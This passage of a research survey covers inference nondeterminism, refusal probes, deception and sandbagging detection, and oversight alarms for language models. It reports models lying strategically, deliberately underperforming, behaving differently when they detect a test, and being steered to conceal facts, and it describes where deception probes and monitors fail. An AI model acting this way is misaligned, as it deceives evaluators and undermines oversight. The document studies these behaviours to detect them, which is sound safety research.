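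The score is hard to interpret because the training set contained only refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. The probe, like the original refusal direction, may therefore detect harmfulness instead of refusal. A high score in the middle of the reasoning might then indicate only a harmful subject, whether or not the model is going to refuse. The probe was also trained only on the final token before the answer, so its scores may mean something different at earlier tokens.

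The position of the cliff is another reason for doubt. The score falls at a fixed series of tokens that closes the reasoning. The decision to stop reasoning can affect the outcome, but once the closing series has begun, the rest of its tokens are almost certain. Since the refusal rate before a token is the average of the rates after each possible token, a token that is certain can't change the rate. Any fall in the score over those tokens must reflect a change in what the activation represents, not in the probability of refusal.

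When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, it refused more often. This suggests that the later reasoning was moving the model towards compliance even while the probe's score stayed high.

The score may still be useful, since disabling the attention heads that lowered it also reduced harmful answers. But that doesn't show when the outcome became likely. *Beyond a Single Direction* found that refusal in the DeepSeek Llama model depends on both the activations and the written reasoning, so reading either alone could mislead.

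A direct test would compare a probe's score with the refusal rate measured by resampling, on the same prefixes. The experimenter would train the probe only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, using activations from many points in the reasoning. If prefixes with a score of 0.8 led to refusal in about 80% of continuations, and the score jumped at the same sentences as the refusal rate, the probe could replace most of the resampling. An overseer could then estimate the probability of refusal while the model is still reasoning, without generating millions of extra tokens.

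## Small differences that grow during generation

A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so one different token can change the rest of a response. Suppose a model refuses a request, then complies after an experimenter shifts its activations by 1% of their norm. The shift may have caused the change, but so may a different random draw during sampling or a rounding error in the last digit of a logit.

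### Why identical requests get different responses

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A graphics processor handles several requests together as a batch and often adds numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different logits on a busy server than on a quiet one.

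This affects even greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The model gave 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When Thinking Machines made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the faster of two versions with this change took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds without it.

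Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two tokens' logits must be for batching to change which token is most probable. They ran ordinary text through Qwen2.5-0.5B one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, and at all 62 the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. On another graphics processor, the count varied with the number format, from no changes with 32-bit numbers to 45 with float16 and 320 with bfloat16. Both float16 and bfloat16 use 16 bits, but bfloat16 keeps fewer digits.

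Changes that are rare at any one position are more likely to appear somewhere in a long response. A fine-tuned version of the model answered 256 school maths problems, and 53.8% of its responses differed between batch sizes of 1 and 32. The most probable token had changed at 197 of about 30,000 positions, or 0.65%. If such changes occur independently, an average response of 119 tokens has a 54% chance of containing at least one, which matches the measured 53.8%.

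Numerical variation affects borderline prompts most. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it hardly affected token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. This is expected, because a small change in the log-odds moves a probability most when it is near 50%. Commercial services show a similar pattern. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) collected thousands of completions from OpenAI's models with fixed random seeds and found that the differences between them were sparse and concentrated at a few token positions.

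### Repeating the run without the push

The basic control is to repeat the unperturbed run under the same numerical settings and see how often the outcome changes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every sequence twice on its own before trying larger batches. The repeats never differed, so they could attribute the 62 changes to the batch.

A good control for steering is to run the steering code with a push of length zero, using the same hardware, number format and batch. If 5% of outcomes change with the zero push and 7% with the real push, most of the changes are unrelated to the direction under study.

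Fixing the batch size isn't enough to make the runs comparable. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone and studied how responses diverged when the software reused stored results for the start of a prompt instead of recomputing them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that scheduling, precision and software versions can also alter the result. The effect of batch size can also depend on the length of the text. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, changing the batch size had no numerical effect on sequences of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 altered the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of positions. A control on text of the wrong length could therefore miss the noise.

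It also helps to record the first token at which two responses differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) calls this position the divergence index and measures it across 12 hardware and software configurations. If an experimenter starts changing the model's internal state at token 50 but the responses already differ at token 30, the change can't have caused that first difference.

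Random sampling adds much more variation than rounding. Many of the harmful prompts in Larsen's repeated runs changed category with no edit to the activations. Suppose the model complies with probability p without a push and q with one. If an experimenter samples one response of each kind, the chance that they differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If a model complies with a prompt half the time without a push, then independently sampled responses with and without the push will differ in compliance 50% of the time, whatever the push does. A push that makes the model comply every time would produce as many flips on average as one that does nothing. On borderline prompts, the experimenter therefore has to compare compliance rates over many samples instead of counting flips between pairs. Reusing the random seed makes the pairs more comparable, but only until their first different token.

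### A loop that feeds back an average

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simplified loop in which one can follow the growth of small differences exactly. Ordinary generation chooses one token at each step and appends it to the input. The program in this study instead takes the embeddings of all possible next tokens, which are the vectors that represent them at the model's input, and averages them, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Each new average replaces the previous one in the position after a fixed prompt, so the input never gets longer.

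Let x be the vector the model reads, z(x) the resulting logits, T the temperature and E the matrix whose rows are the token embeddings. Each step computes

F(x) = Eᵀ softmax(z(x)/T)

Many models use the same embeddings at the input and the output. For these, the derivative of the loop is

DF = (1/T) · Σ · J

where J is the Jacobian of the network from x to its final activation, and Σ is the covariance of the embeddings under the next-token probabilities. The covariance is large when the probability is spread over tokens with very different embeddings, because a small change in the logits then moves the average a long way.

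If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the covariance is proportional to p(1 − p). The table gives p(1 − p)/T, the part of the derivative that depends on how probability is split between the two tokens.

| Gap between the two logits | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.007 | almost 0 |

Lowering the temperature makes the loop ten times as sensitive at an exact tie, but removes nearly all of its sensitivity when one token is clearly ahead.

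Jones ran the loop in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the temperature and on steering, it either settled into repeating text, such as "is it is it", or became chaotic. Here, a loop is chaotic if it has no detected period and a positive Lyapunov exponent, measured over steps of the loop instead of layers. In the smallest model, steering along a direction for philosophy made 6.8% of the tested settings chaotic. Three random directions of the same length made 7.6% to 12.5% chaotic, so chaos does not indicate that a direction represents anything in particular.

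Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches, which alters the rounding. The text changed in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. When the matrix shapes were held fixed, every repeat was bit-for-bit identical. The chaotic runs separated at about the time expected from their exponents. For instance, at an exponent of 0.3 per step, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ takes about 107 steps to reach 1%.

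These loops used 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise than the formats people usually use to run language models. In bfloat16, almost all runs separated within two steps, including the periodic ones.

### How much of this reaches real answers

Jones also tested Soft Thinking, a reasoning method that feeds back averaged embeddings but keeps the growing text. Changing the batch size from 16 to 8 altered 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 256 school maths problems with Soft Thinking, compared with 2.3% with ordinary greedy reasoning. The averaging doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the same change still altered 17.6% of answers when the Soft Thinking pipeline fed back only the most probable token. That pipeline answered at most 30% of the problems correctly, compared with 89% for ordinary reasoning.

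In three reasoning models that sampled their tokens normally, changing the batch layout between two runs changed 10% to 22% of answers. Answers changed only on problems where at least one run hit a length limit, and stayed the same in all 477 cases where both runs finished within the limits. Different texts can evidently lead to the same answer. However, a maths problem has a correct answer, which may make this more likely, and a borderline request may not have an equivalent, so the effect on refusals needs to be measured separately.

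Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for chaos in chain-of-thought reasoning. They added tiny random vectors to the prompt's embeddings in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and used greedy decoding. In about 90% of pairs of runs, both runs at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their activations could shrink. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly moved apart. When Jaca and colleagues limited how far back the model could attend, some windows of intermediate length kept the runs together permanently, because the altered prompt dropped out of reach before any token had changed. This is good evidence that attention carries the disturbance forward.

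The evidence for chaos is weaker. Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a robust overall Lyapunov exponent, because the distance grew in jumps instead of exponentially. Near-ties alone could produce such jumps. If a disturbance stays the same size and 0.65% of positions are close enough to a tie for it to change the token, the first different token comes after about 150 tokens on average. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical rounding disturbance in their model varied by only about 5% with position in the text, which fits this simpler explanation. The disturbances in *Chaos in reason* were also close in size to float16 rounding errors, so repeating the unperturbed run is especially important there.

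### Escape from repetition loops

Ordinary generation can also get stuck repeating a phrase. Farid let GPT-2 and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts greedily for 320 tokens, and 37 runs of each model ended in a loop. With random sampling, the model leaves the loop when it draws a different token. If the repeated token's logit is Δ above that of a single competitor, the chance of leaving at that step is

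1/(1 + exp(Δ/T)) ≈ exp(−Δ/T) when Δ is much larger than T

The approximation has the same form as the Arrhenius law, which describes how often molecules have enough energy to cross a barrier and react. Here the logit gap is the barrier. The two forms match exactly because softmax has the same form as the distribution of energies in physics, so the formula by itself adds little information beyond the logits.

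The barrier to leaving a cycle grows as the cycle repeats. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap in a cycle rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. With a single competing token at those gaps, the chance of leaving the cycle at a temperature of 0.5 would be 33%, 0.9% and 0.07% respectively. Each repetition adds more of the same text to the context, which makes the next repetition more likely.

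In most loops the barrier eventually levelled off, so escape remained possible given enough time. The temperature at which half of the loops would break fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. Barriers were higher in larger Pythia models, up to the largest tested (1 billion parameters). If refusals also reinforce themselves as they continue, a push that works at the tenth token might fail at the hundredth, but these experiments don't test that.

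### Predictions and analogies

Farid reviewed about 200 papers and marked how well the evidence supports each use of a concept from dynamical systems. "Proved" means proved for a mathematical model of the system, which may be simpler than a real language model. The table shows eight of the 15 concepts, and a dash means Farid found no study.

| Concept | Across layers | Across generated text |
|---|---|---|
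| Lyapunov exponents | Measured | Measured |
| Basins | Measured | Conjectured |
| Long-lived temporary states | Proved | Conjectured |
| Repeating cycles | – | Measured |
| Period doubling | – | Measured |
| Escape through random noise | – | Proved and measured |
| Slow passage past a vanished state | – | – |
| Fractal boundaries | – | – |

The entry for Lyapunov exponents across generated text is based on Jones's averaged loop and the divergence that Jaca and colleagues observed. Farid separately lists the exponent for ordinary generation as unmeasured.

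A fractal boundary is jagged at every scale. Researchers have found such boundaries between training settings that work and ones that fail, but the table has no study of them across layers or generated text. If they exist there, more precise measurements would help less than expected. Halving the measurement error normally halves the share of cases too close to the boundary to classify, but with a strongly fractal boundary it might reduce that share by only 13%. A model has finitely many layers, each usually a smooth function, so a boundary computed in one pass can't be jagged at every scale. It could still be jagged at the scales an experimenter can measure. An experimenter could test this by varying the strength of a push in finer and finer steps, down to the level of rounding noise, and counting how often the outcome changes.

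Bifurcation theory describes how a system's stable states appear, vanish or change as someone varies a setting. In Jones's loop it makes accurate numerical predictions. At one steering strength, the cycle "is it" meets an unstable cycle and both vanish. Just beyond that strength, the loop still lingers near the place where they were. Let u be the position along the critical direction and ε the distance past the critical strength. Near the vanished cycle, one pass through its two steps gives approximately

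u → u + aε + bu²

with a and b calculated from the network's derivatives. For ε = 10⁻⁵ the formula predicts 71 passes through the slow region, and the network took 71. Jones then fixed forecasts in advance for four other such points, and 42 of 48 were within one pass of the measured time. In the same loop, some cycles repeatedly doubled in length as the steering strength changed. The ratio between successive intervals reached 4.6688, close to the universal value of 4.6692.

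No comparable prediction exists for a model that switches from refusing to complying in ordinary text, so calling that switch a bifurcation is still an analogy. Making such a prediction would require a continuous state to follow through the response, a setting to vary, and a measured derivative showing that one regime loses stability at the switch.

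## Boundaries between honest and deceptive behaviour

A reader can usually tell from a response alone whether a model has refused. Whether it has lied also depends on what the model represents as true, which the response may not show. For example, "I do not know the answer" is honest only if the model lacks that knowledge. The experimenter therefore has to establish both what the model says and what it represents as true, and steering the activations could change either. If steering makes a model give a false answer, the model may be lying or it may be mistaken.

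### What counts as deception

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of a lie from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 honest and dishonest responses by four open models. A lie is a statement that the model believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when it is not under pressure to lie. An experimenter can therefore measure belief by asking the same question under neutral conditions. Four outcomes can look alike in a transcript but need different evidence to identify.

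| Outcome | Example | What the experimenter has to show |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A model gives a wrong date that it learned in training | The statement is false |
| Instructed lying | A prompt tells the model to play a dishonest character | The model gives the true answer without the instruction |
| Strategic deception | A model hides a mistake because admitting it would work against its goal | The model represents the truth, and the lie serves a goal |
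| Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging | A model fails a test that it could pass | The model can do the task under other conditions |

*When Thinking LLMs Lie* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) counts a response as strategic deception only if the chain of thought acknowledges both the truth and the choice to depart from it. That makes intent easier to check, but it excludes models that lie without writing down why. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) also counts selective omission and technically valid but misleading reasoning as deception, and checking each statement against a list of facts would miss both.

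### Directions for true and false statements

Early work compared language models' activations on simple true and false statements. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found a direction by taking the difference between the mean activations for the two groups. Shifting activations along this direction made the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false.

This is evidence that models use the direction to judge statements. But pushing a model across the boundary between "true" and "false" makes it misjudge a statement, which is different from deception, where the model judges the statement correctly and says something else.

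Truth directions also depend on the form of the sentence. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that linear probes often failed when statements changed from affirmative to negated, and that using two directions, one for truth and one for negation, generalized better across datasets. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that a truth probe trained on bare statements could perform poorly on chat conversations.

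### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). For one training set, they instructed Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world. On tests of more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe detected 95–99% of deceptive responses.

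In later tests, however, probes trained on similar pairs of instructions were close to chance on most of Liars' Bench at the same false-alarm rate, as Al Zami and colleagues recount. In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, even though they have been shown to know them.

An AUROC of 0.9 on that dataset is weak evidence that a direction represents deception. Of Llama-3.3-70B's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, while most of its honest answers were not, so checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the responses along 1,000 random directions, and the best 2.5% reached at least 0.926.

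To remove the wording cue, they compared 78 lies with 112 honest denials that all used the same sentence. Their three main directions, built by contrasting deceptive and honest role-play, had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, within the range of random directions. They then built a "knowledge direction" from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, writing the same denial into the model's reply each time. The table compares this direction's AUROC with the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded. For the other models, they used similar sets of matched denials.

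| Model | Knowledge direction | Random directions, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

In at least two models, the activations during a denial seem to carry some information about whether the model knows the answer. But the lies and honest denials followed different questions, so the topic may explain part of the result. The Gemma test had only 34 lies, too few for a firm conclusion.

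A probe can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at low false-alarm rates. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The transcripts came from Gemini, while the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the same text. The probe could therefore use only what was visible in the transcript, not what Gemini represented as true.

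*Rift* (2026) provides some evidence for a more general signal. It reports that a detector built on Qwen activations also worked on Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and that the signal carried over between languages. The models were prompted to lie, so they may share a representation of instructed lying, which would be little evidence about strategic deception.

The signal doesn't seem to lie along a single direction. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it and searched again. This produced about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. As with refusal, it may be that only a few of the directions that predict the behaviour, or none, control it.

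### Steering towards and away from lies

Wang and colleagues steered QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, towards lying. The system prompt gave the model a fact that the user didn't know and let the model choose whether to lie or be honest. The user then asked a yes-or-no question about that fact. Without steering, the model never lied. When they added a vector of strength 15 at each of layers 39 to 55, the model lied in 40% of cases and broke the rules for the response in 8%.

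The vector came from 400 statements, each paired with a neutral prompt and with a prompt that threatened the model with deletion if it told the truth. It was the first principal component of the differences in activations between the two prompts, so it may represent the threat, or permission to lie, as much as deception. In one steered response, the model produced the true answer in its chain of thought but interpreted the sentence about choosing to lie as a sign that the user wanted a lie. This is closer to lying on instruction than to a strategy of the model's own.

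In a second experiment, the model played professionals who were secretly doing harm, and a judge scored its answers from 0 for honest to 1 for deceptive. The average score was 0.70 without steering, 0.59 with steering towards honesty and 0.83 with steering away from it. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to be honest lowered the average to 0.53, a larger reduction than the steering vector produced.

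Both experiments measured average shifts at one chosen strength. The main results include no comparison with random vectors, so they don't show whether the shifts came from the specific direction or from any strong disturbance at 17 layers. QwQ-32B was not trained to deceive for these experiments, but the prompts either allowed lying or gave it something to hide.

Al Zami and colleagues included random vectors when they steered Llama-3.3-70B in 27 scenarios where the model had an unfavourable fact and a reason to conceal it. At every token, they added a vector with 30% of the activation's norm to the output of the middle layer. A reader who didn't know which vector had been used scored each answer for disclosure of the fact.

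A direction from deceptive role-play lowered the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20 (95% interval for the drop, 0.13 to 0.41). Two random directions had no such effect. The direction of a conventional deception probe lowered the score by only 0.09, and the interval included zero, although the same probe ranked the lies in the denial dataset well.

This is better evidence that a particular direction matters, but the steered answers also picked up the manner of the deceptive characters, so the push may have worked through their style of speech. There was one answer per scenario, and an AI assistant read the answers. In an earlier run on benchmark questions, where the push wasn't scaled to the activation's norm, it had no more effect than pushes in random directions. The experiment doesn't show where the model switches from disclosure to concealment in any single scenario.

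### Adding noise to models that hide ability

For sandbagging, the experimenter can often check the hidden ability directly. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that random noise should rarely make an honest model better, but might disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform. They added Gaussian noise to the weights, raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and repeated this with five random seeds. Their measure was the improvement ratio,

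φ = m/b

where b is the accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy at any noise level.

When models were told to underperform, noise raised accuracy significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test. The ratio of the best accuracy with noise to the accuracy without it ranged from 1.18 to 10.29, compared with 1.00 to 1.14 for the same models without that instruction. The size of this ratio can mislead, because a gain of 45 percentage points gives a ratio of 10 when accuracy starts at 5% but only 1.9 when it starts at 50%. Taking the best of about 100 noise levels also lifts the ratio above 1 by chance, so the results without the instruction are a necessary comparison.

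In one test, Mistral Large had instructions to do its best on 30 maths problems, but it also read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved two-thirds of the problems, and two noisy versions solved all of them. When the note said that poor performance would prevent deployment, noise improved its score by at most 7.5%. This is one small test, but it suggests that the method can work on a model that researchers didn't train or instruct to hide its ability.

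Unlike in the steering experiments, the random perturbation here is the treatment. If it restores accuracy, the underperformance is more fragile than the ability it hides. The noise level doesn't measure distance in activation space, because weight noise changes every activation at once.

The UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic later tested the method on harder cases. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which imitated a weaker model unless a hidden cue was present. A blue team tried to identify those two using transcripts, prompts and deception probes, but classified only one of the five models correctly.

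The probes gave higher scores to one sandbagging model but missed the other. They also raised false alarms on a harmless model that the red team had trained to overuse double negatives. This problem resembles the older confusion between falsehood and negation.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues added noise to the models. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it was performing well. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios varied too much between tasks to identify a sandbagging model reliably. Models that had only been told to underperform typically had ratios of about 2. Training on a single correct demonstration fully restored the hidden ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too.

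Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that noise recovered only 0–3% of the lost accuracy in eleven password-locked models. Such models are trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Tice and colleagues had obtained three- and fivefold improvements in two password-locked models, so the result may depend on how the lock was trained. An improvement under noise gives an overseer reason to investigate, but a lack of improvement does not rule out hidden ability.

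### A threshold in password-locked models

Le and colleagues also came closest to locating a boundary. They computed a difference-of-means direction v between activations with and without the password. Instead of adding a fixed push, they set each activation's coordinate along v to a chosen value t:

h → h − (h · v)v + tv

Editing five layers, with t set to the average value it had when the password was present, recovered 94–101% of the lost accuracy in all eleven models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The same edit with a random direction recovered at most 1%.

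They then varied t in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On a scale where 0 is the locked average and 1 the unlocked average, accuracy stayed low at first, rose sharply around 0.61 and then levelled off. The coordinate averaged −28 in the locked state and +68 in the unlocked state, so the midpoint of the rise was at about +31, 59 units from the locked average. Removing the direction sets the coordinate to zero, which is only 29% of the way from the locked average to the unlocked one. This explains why removal recovered just 26% of the gap in this model.

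Le and colleagues describe this as a gate with a threshold, but a steadily changing margin could produce much the same curve. The middle 80% of the rise in accuracy took 0.32 of the distance between the locked and unlocked states. If accuracy followed a sigmoid, its log-odds would rise steadily by 4.4/0.32, or about 14, over the full distance, from −8.4 in the locked state to +5.4 in the unlocked one, and accuracy would still look flat at both ends. Averaging over questions could also hide differences in where each one flips.

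The crossing point is an average for one small model, based on three training runs and reported without the activation's norm. Researchers also trained the model to have two distinct states, which makes a boundary between them easier to find.

A variant of the experiment used reinforcement learning to make models underperform whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Setting the coordinate also closed 95–101% of the performance gap there, in three model families. But in three of four runs where the trained behaviour was spread across a longer answer, Le and colleagues found no edit that restored ability without harming fluency.

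The direction also depended on how the underperformance arose. Directions from instructed sandbagging were almost at right angles to those from password locks, and recovered about 0% of the ability that the locks hid. So an overseer couldn't safely use a direction from a password-locked model to test a model that underperforms for other reasons. Le and colleagues did not test naturally occurring sandbagging.

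### Steering a model's belief that it is being tested

A model that behaves well only when it represents its situation as a test misleads its evaluators, even if it never says anything false. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) tried to change that representation in three reasoning models. They trained probes to distinguish ordinary reasoning from passages in which a model considered whether it was being tested. They then edited selected rows of the MLP weights by adding or subtracting multiples of the probe's vector.

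Editing the models towards lower awareness removed all mentions of evaluation from their reasoning on a sample of 100 harmful requests, down from 7–23% of cases before the edit. In a separate test, Abdelnabi and Salem asked the models to carry out 150 harmful tasks with a simulated tool. The table gives the share of tasks the models carried out when the tasks named real organisations.

| Model | Unedited | Less test-aware | More test-aware |
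|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Lowering test awareness made Qwen3 about twice as likely to comply. Compliance fell slightly in the other two models, but with only 150 tasks, that could be chance. Raising awareness made those two models more compliant, perhaps because they treated the tasks as having no real consequences. So test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. The main experiments include no random edits of equal size, and they measure average rates at chosen edit strengths, not the point where any one task changes from refusal to compliance.

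Removing a model's mentions of being tested also doesn't prove that it has stopped representing the prompt as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which other researchers trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards "deployment" reduced this behaviour. A later study used the hints to find cases where the model treated a prompt as a test without saying so in its reasoning. The hints make the effect of steering easy to verify, but the model uses them this way only because it was trained to.

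Gurnee and colleagues exposed harmful behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by removing directions for words such as "fake". This suggests that awareness of a test can affect behaviour in production models too, but it doesn't show how much of the representation must be removed before the behaviour changes.

### Why no distance has been reported

None of these experiments measures the smallest push that turns an honest answer to an individual prompt into a deceptive one, or the reverse. An experimenter could look for it by varying the strength of the push on borderline prompts, as with refusal. At each strength, they would also have to ask the underlying question under neutral conditions, with the push still applied, to check that the model's belief had not changed.

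That check fails if the push makes the model lie everywhere, because the model will then lie under neutral conditions too, and the lie will count as a sincere mistake under the Liars' Bench definition. The experimenter therefore needs evidence of belief that doesn't depend on the model's direct answer. One option is a task that requires the fact but gives the model no reason to hide it, such as a calculation that uses a date it has just misreported. A correct result would suggest that the model still represents the true date, but a wrong one would be inconclusive, since the push might have damaged the calculation or extended the lie to it.

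## Using boundary measurements for oversight

Researchers have not yet measured how far an honest answer lies from a deceptive one, so most attempts to use boundaries for oversight concern refusal or a model's persona. An overseer could use boundary measurements to raise an alarm when a model is close to a boundary, to test before release how hard its behaviour is to flip, to keep its activations within a safe range, or to guide training that moves the boundary further away.

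### An alarm for small margins

A margin alarm has to estimate the margin while the model is in use. A developer could measure the refusal rate for each of many requests by repeated sampling, then train a probe to predict the log-odds of refusal from the activation at the end of the prompt. The alarm might go off whenever the estimate falls between −3 and +3. At those limits the less likely outcome has about a 5% chance, so accurate estimates would catch every request where that chance is higher. When the alarm goes off, the system could sample more responses, use a larger model to check them or pass the conversation to a person.

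Howard and colleagues built the closest existing system, to protect refusals when a model samples tokens at high temperature. At temperature 2.0, their seven models kept an average of 91.9% of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding. Depending on the model, 15–38% of the refused prompts led to at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries.

To prevent this, the program first generates the opening of a greedy response and checks whether it is a refusal. This raised the share of refusals kept to 98.3% and added 2.2–4.3% to the median response time for prompts the model answered. In a faster version, a probe estimates the chance of refusal from the last prompt token, and only prompts with intermediate scores get the check. This cut the delay to at most 0.5%. But both versions only preserve the model's default decision, so they don't help if the default is to comply with a dangerous request.

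Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini detect harmful requests rather than small margins, but they have many of the same practical problems. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares their main probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge.

| Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
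|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe takes less than a ten-thousandth as much compute to run as the judge, because the model has already computed the activations. But a probe that works on short prompts can fail on long ones. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long inputs, probably because a few harmful tokens barely affect such an average. Training on long inputs solved the problem but took 22 times as much compute. The main probe avoids most of that extra compute by taking its score from the highest-scoring window of ten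 tokens.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 flips from safe to unsafe behaviour, and an alarm catches 95% of the flips but also goes off in 1% of the other conversations. Among 100,000 conversations, the alarm would catch 95 of the 100 flips and raise 999 false alerts. Only about 9% of its 1,094 alerts would be correct. At five minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about 91 hours to find those 95 flips.

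The table shows how precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the false-alarm rate and on how common flips are. The alarm catches 95% of flips in every case.

| False-alarm rate | Precision if 1 in 1,000 flips | Precision if 1 in 10,000 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 9% |
| 0.05% | 66% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 49% |

A second check can raise precision. If it also catches 95% of flips and confirms 1% of the false alarms, 90% of the remaining alarms are right. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the same conversations tend to cause false alarms in both checks, so that the second confirms 20% of the first's false alarms, precision is only 31%.

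Both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have tested such combinations. Kramár and colleagues passed the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain to a larger model. The combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the larger model alone, though the uncertainty in this comparison was large. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic and used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier Anthropic system that ran a single classifier on every exchange.

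A small pilot at Dartmouth illustrates why a high AUROC is not enough. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 800 harmful prompts with added text designed to make it comply, and obtained 47 harmful answers. A detector averaged the activations over the first eight response tokens and checked whether the average was closer to those of earlier harmful answers or earlier refusals. On a test set of 14 harmful answers and 226 refusals, its AUROC was 0.960, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful answer had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen refusal.

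The detector's area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) was only 0.587. AUPRC is roughly the average precision, or share of alarms that are correct, as the experimenter lowers the cutoff to catch more harmful answers. Guessing would give about 0.058, the share of harmful answers in the test set, so the detector did ten times better than chance but still raised many false alarms. The reported accuracy and F1 score imply that it caught 13 of the 14 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 27 of the 226 refusals. If only one in 1,000 responses were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, under 1% of its alarms would be correct.

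The detector also uses activations from the response, so it may partly be detecting the opening words of a refusal. To act before the model starts to answer, an overseer would need to predict the outcome from the prompt alone, which Xu notes remains difficult.

### A stress test before release

A developer could also measure how large a push it takes to flip a model before releasing it. A reasonable procedure would be:

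1. Choose requests on many subjects, including borderline ones, and establish the usual outcome of each by repeated sampling.
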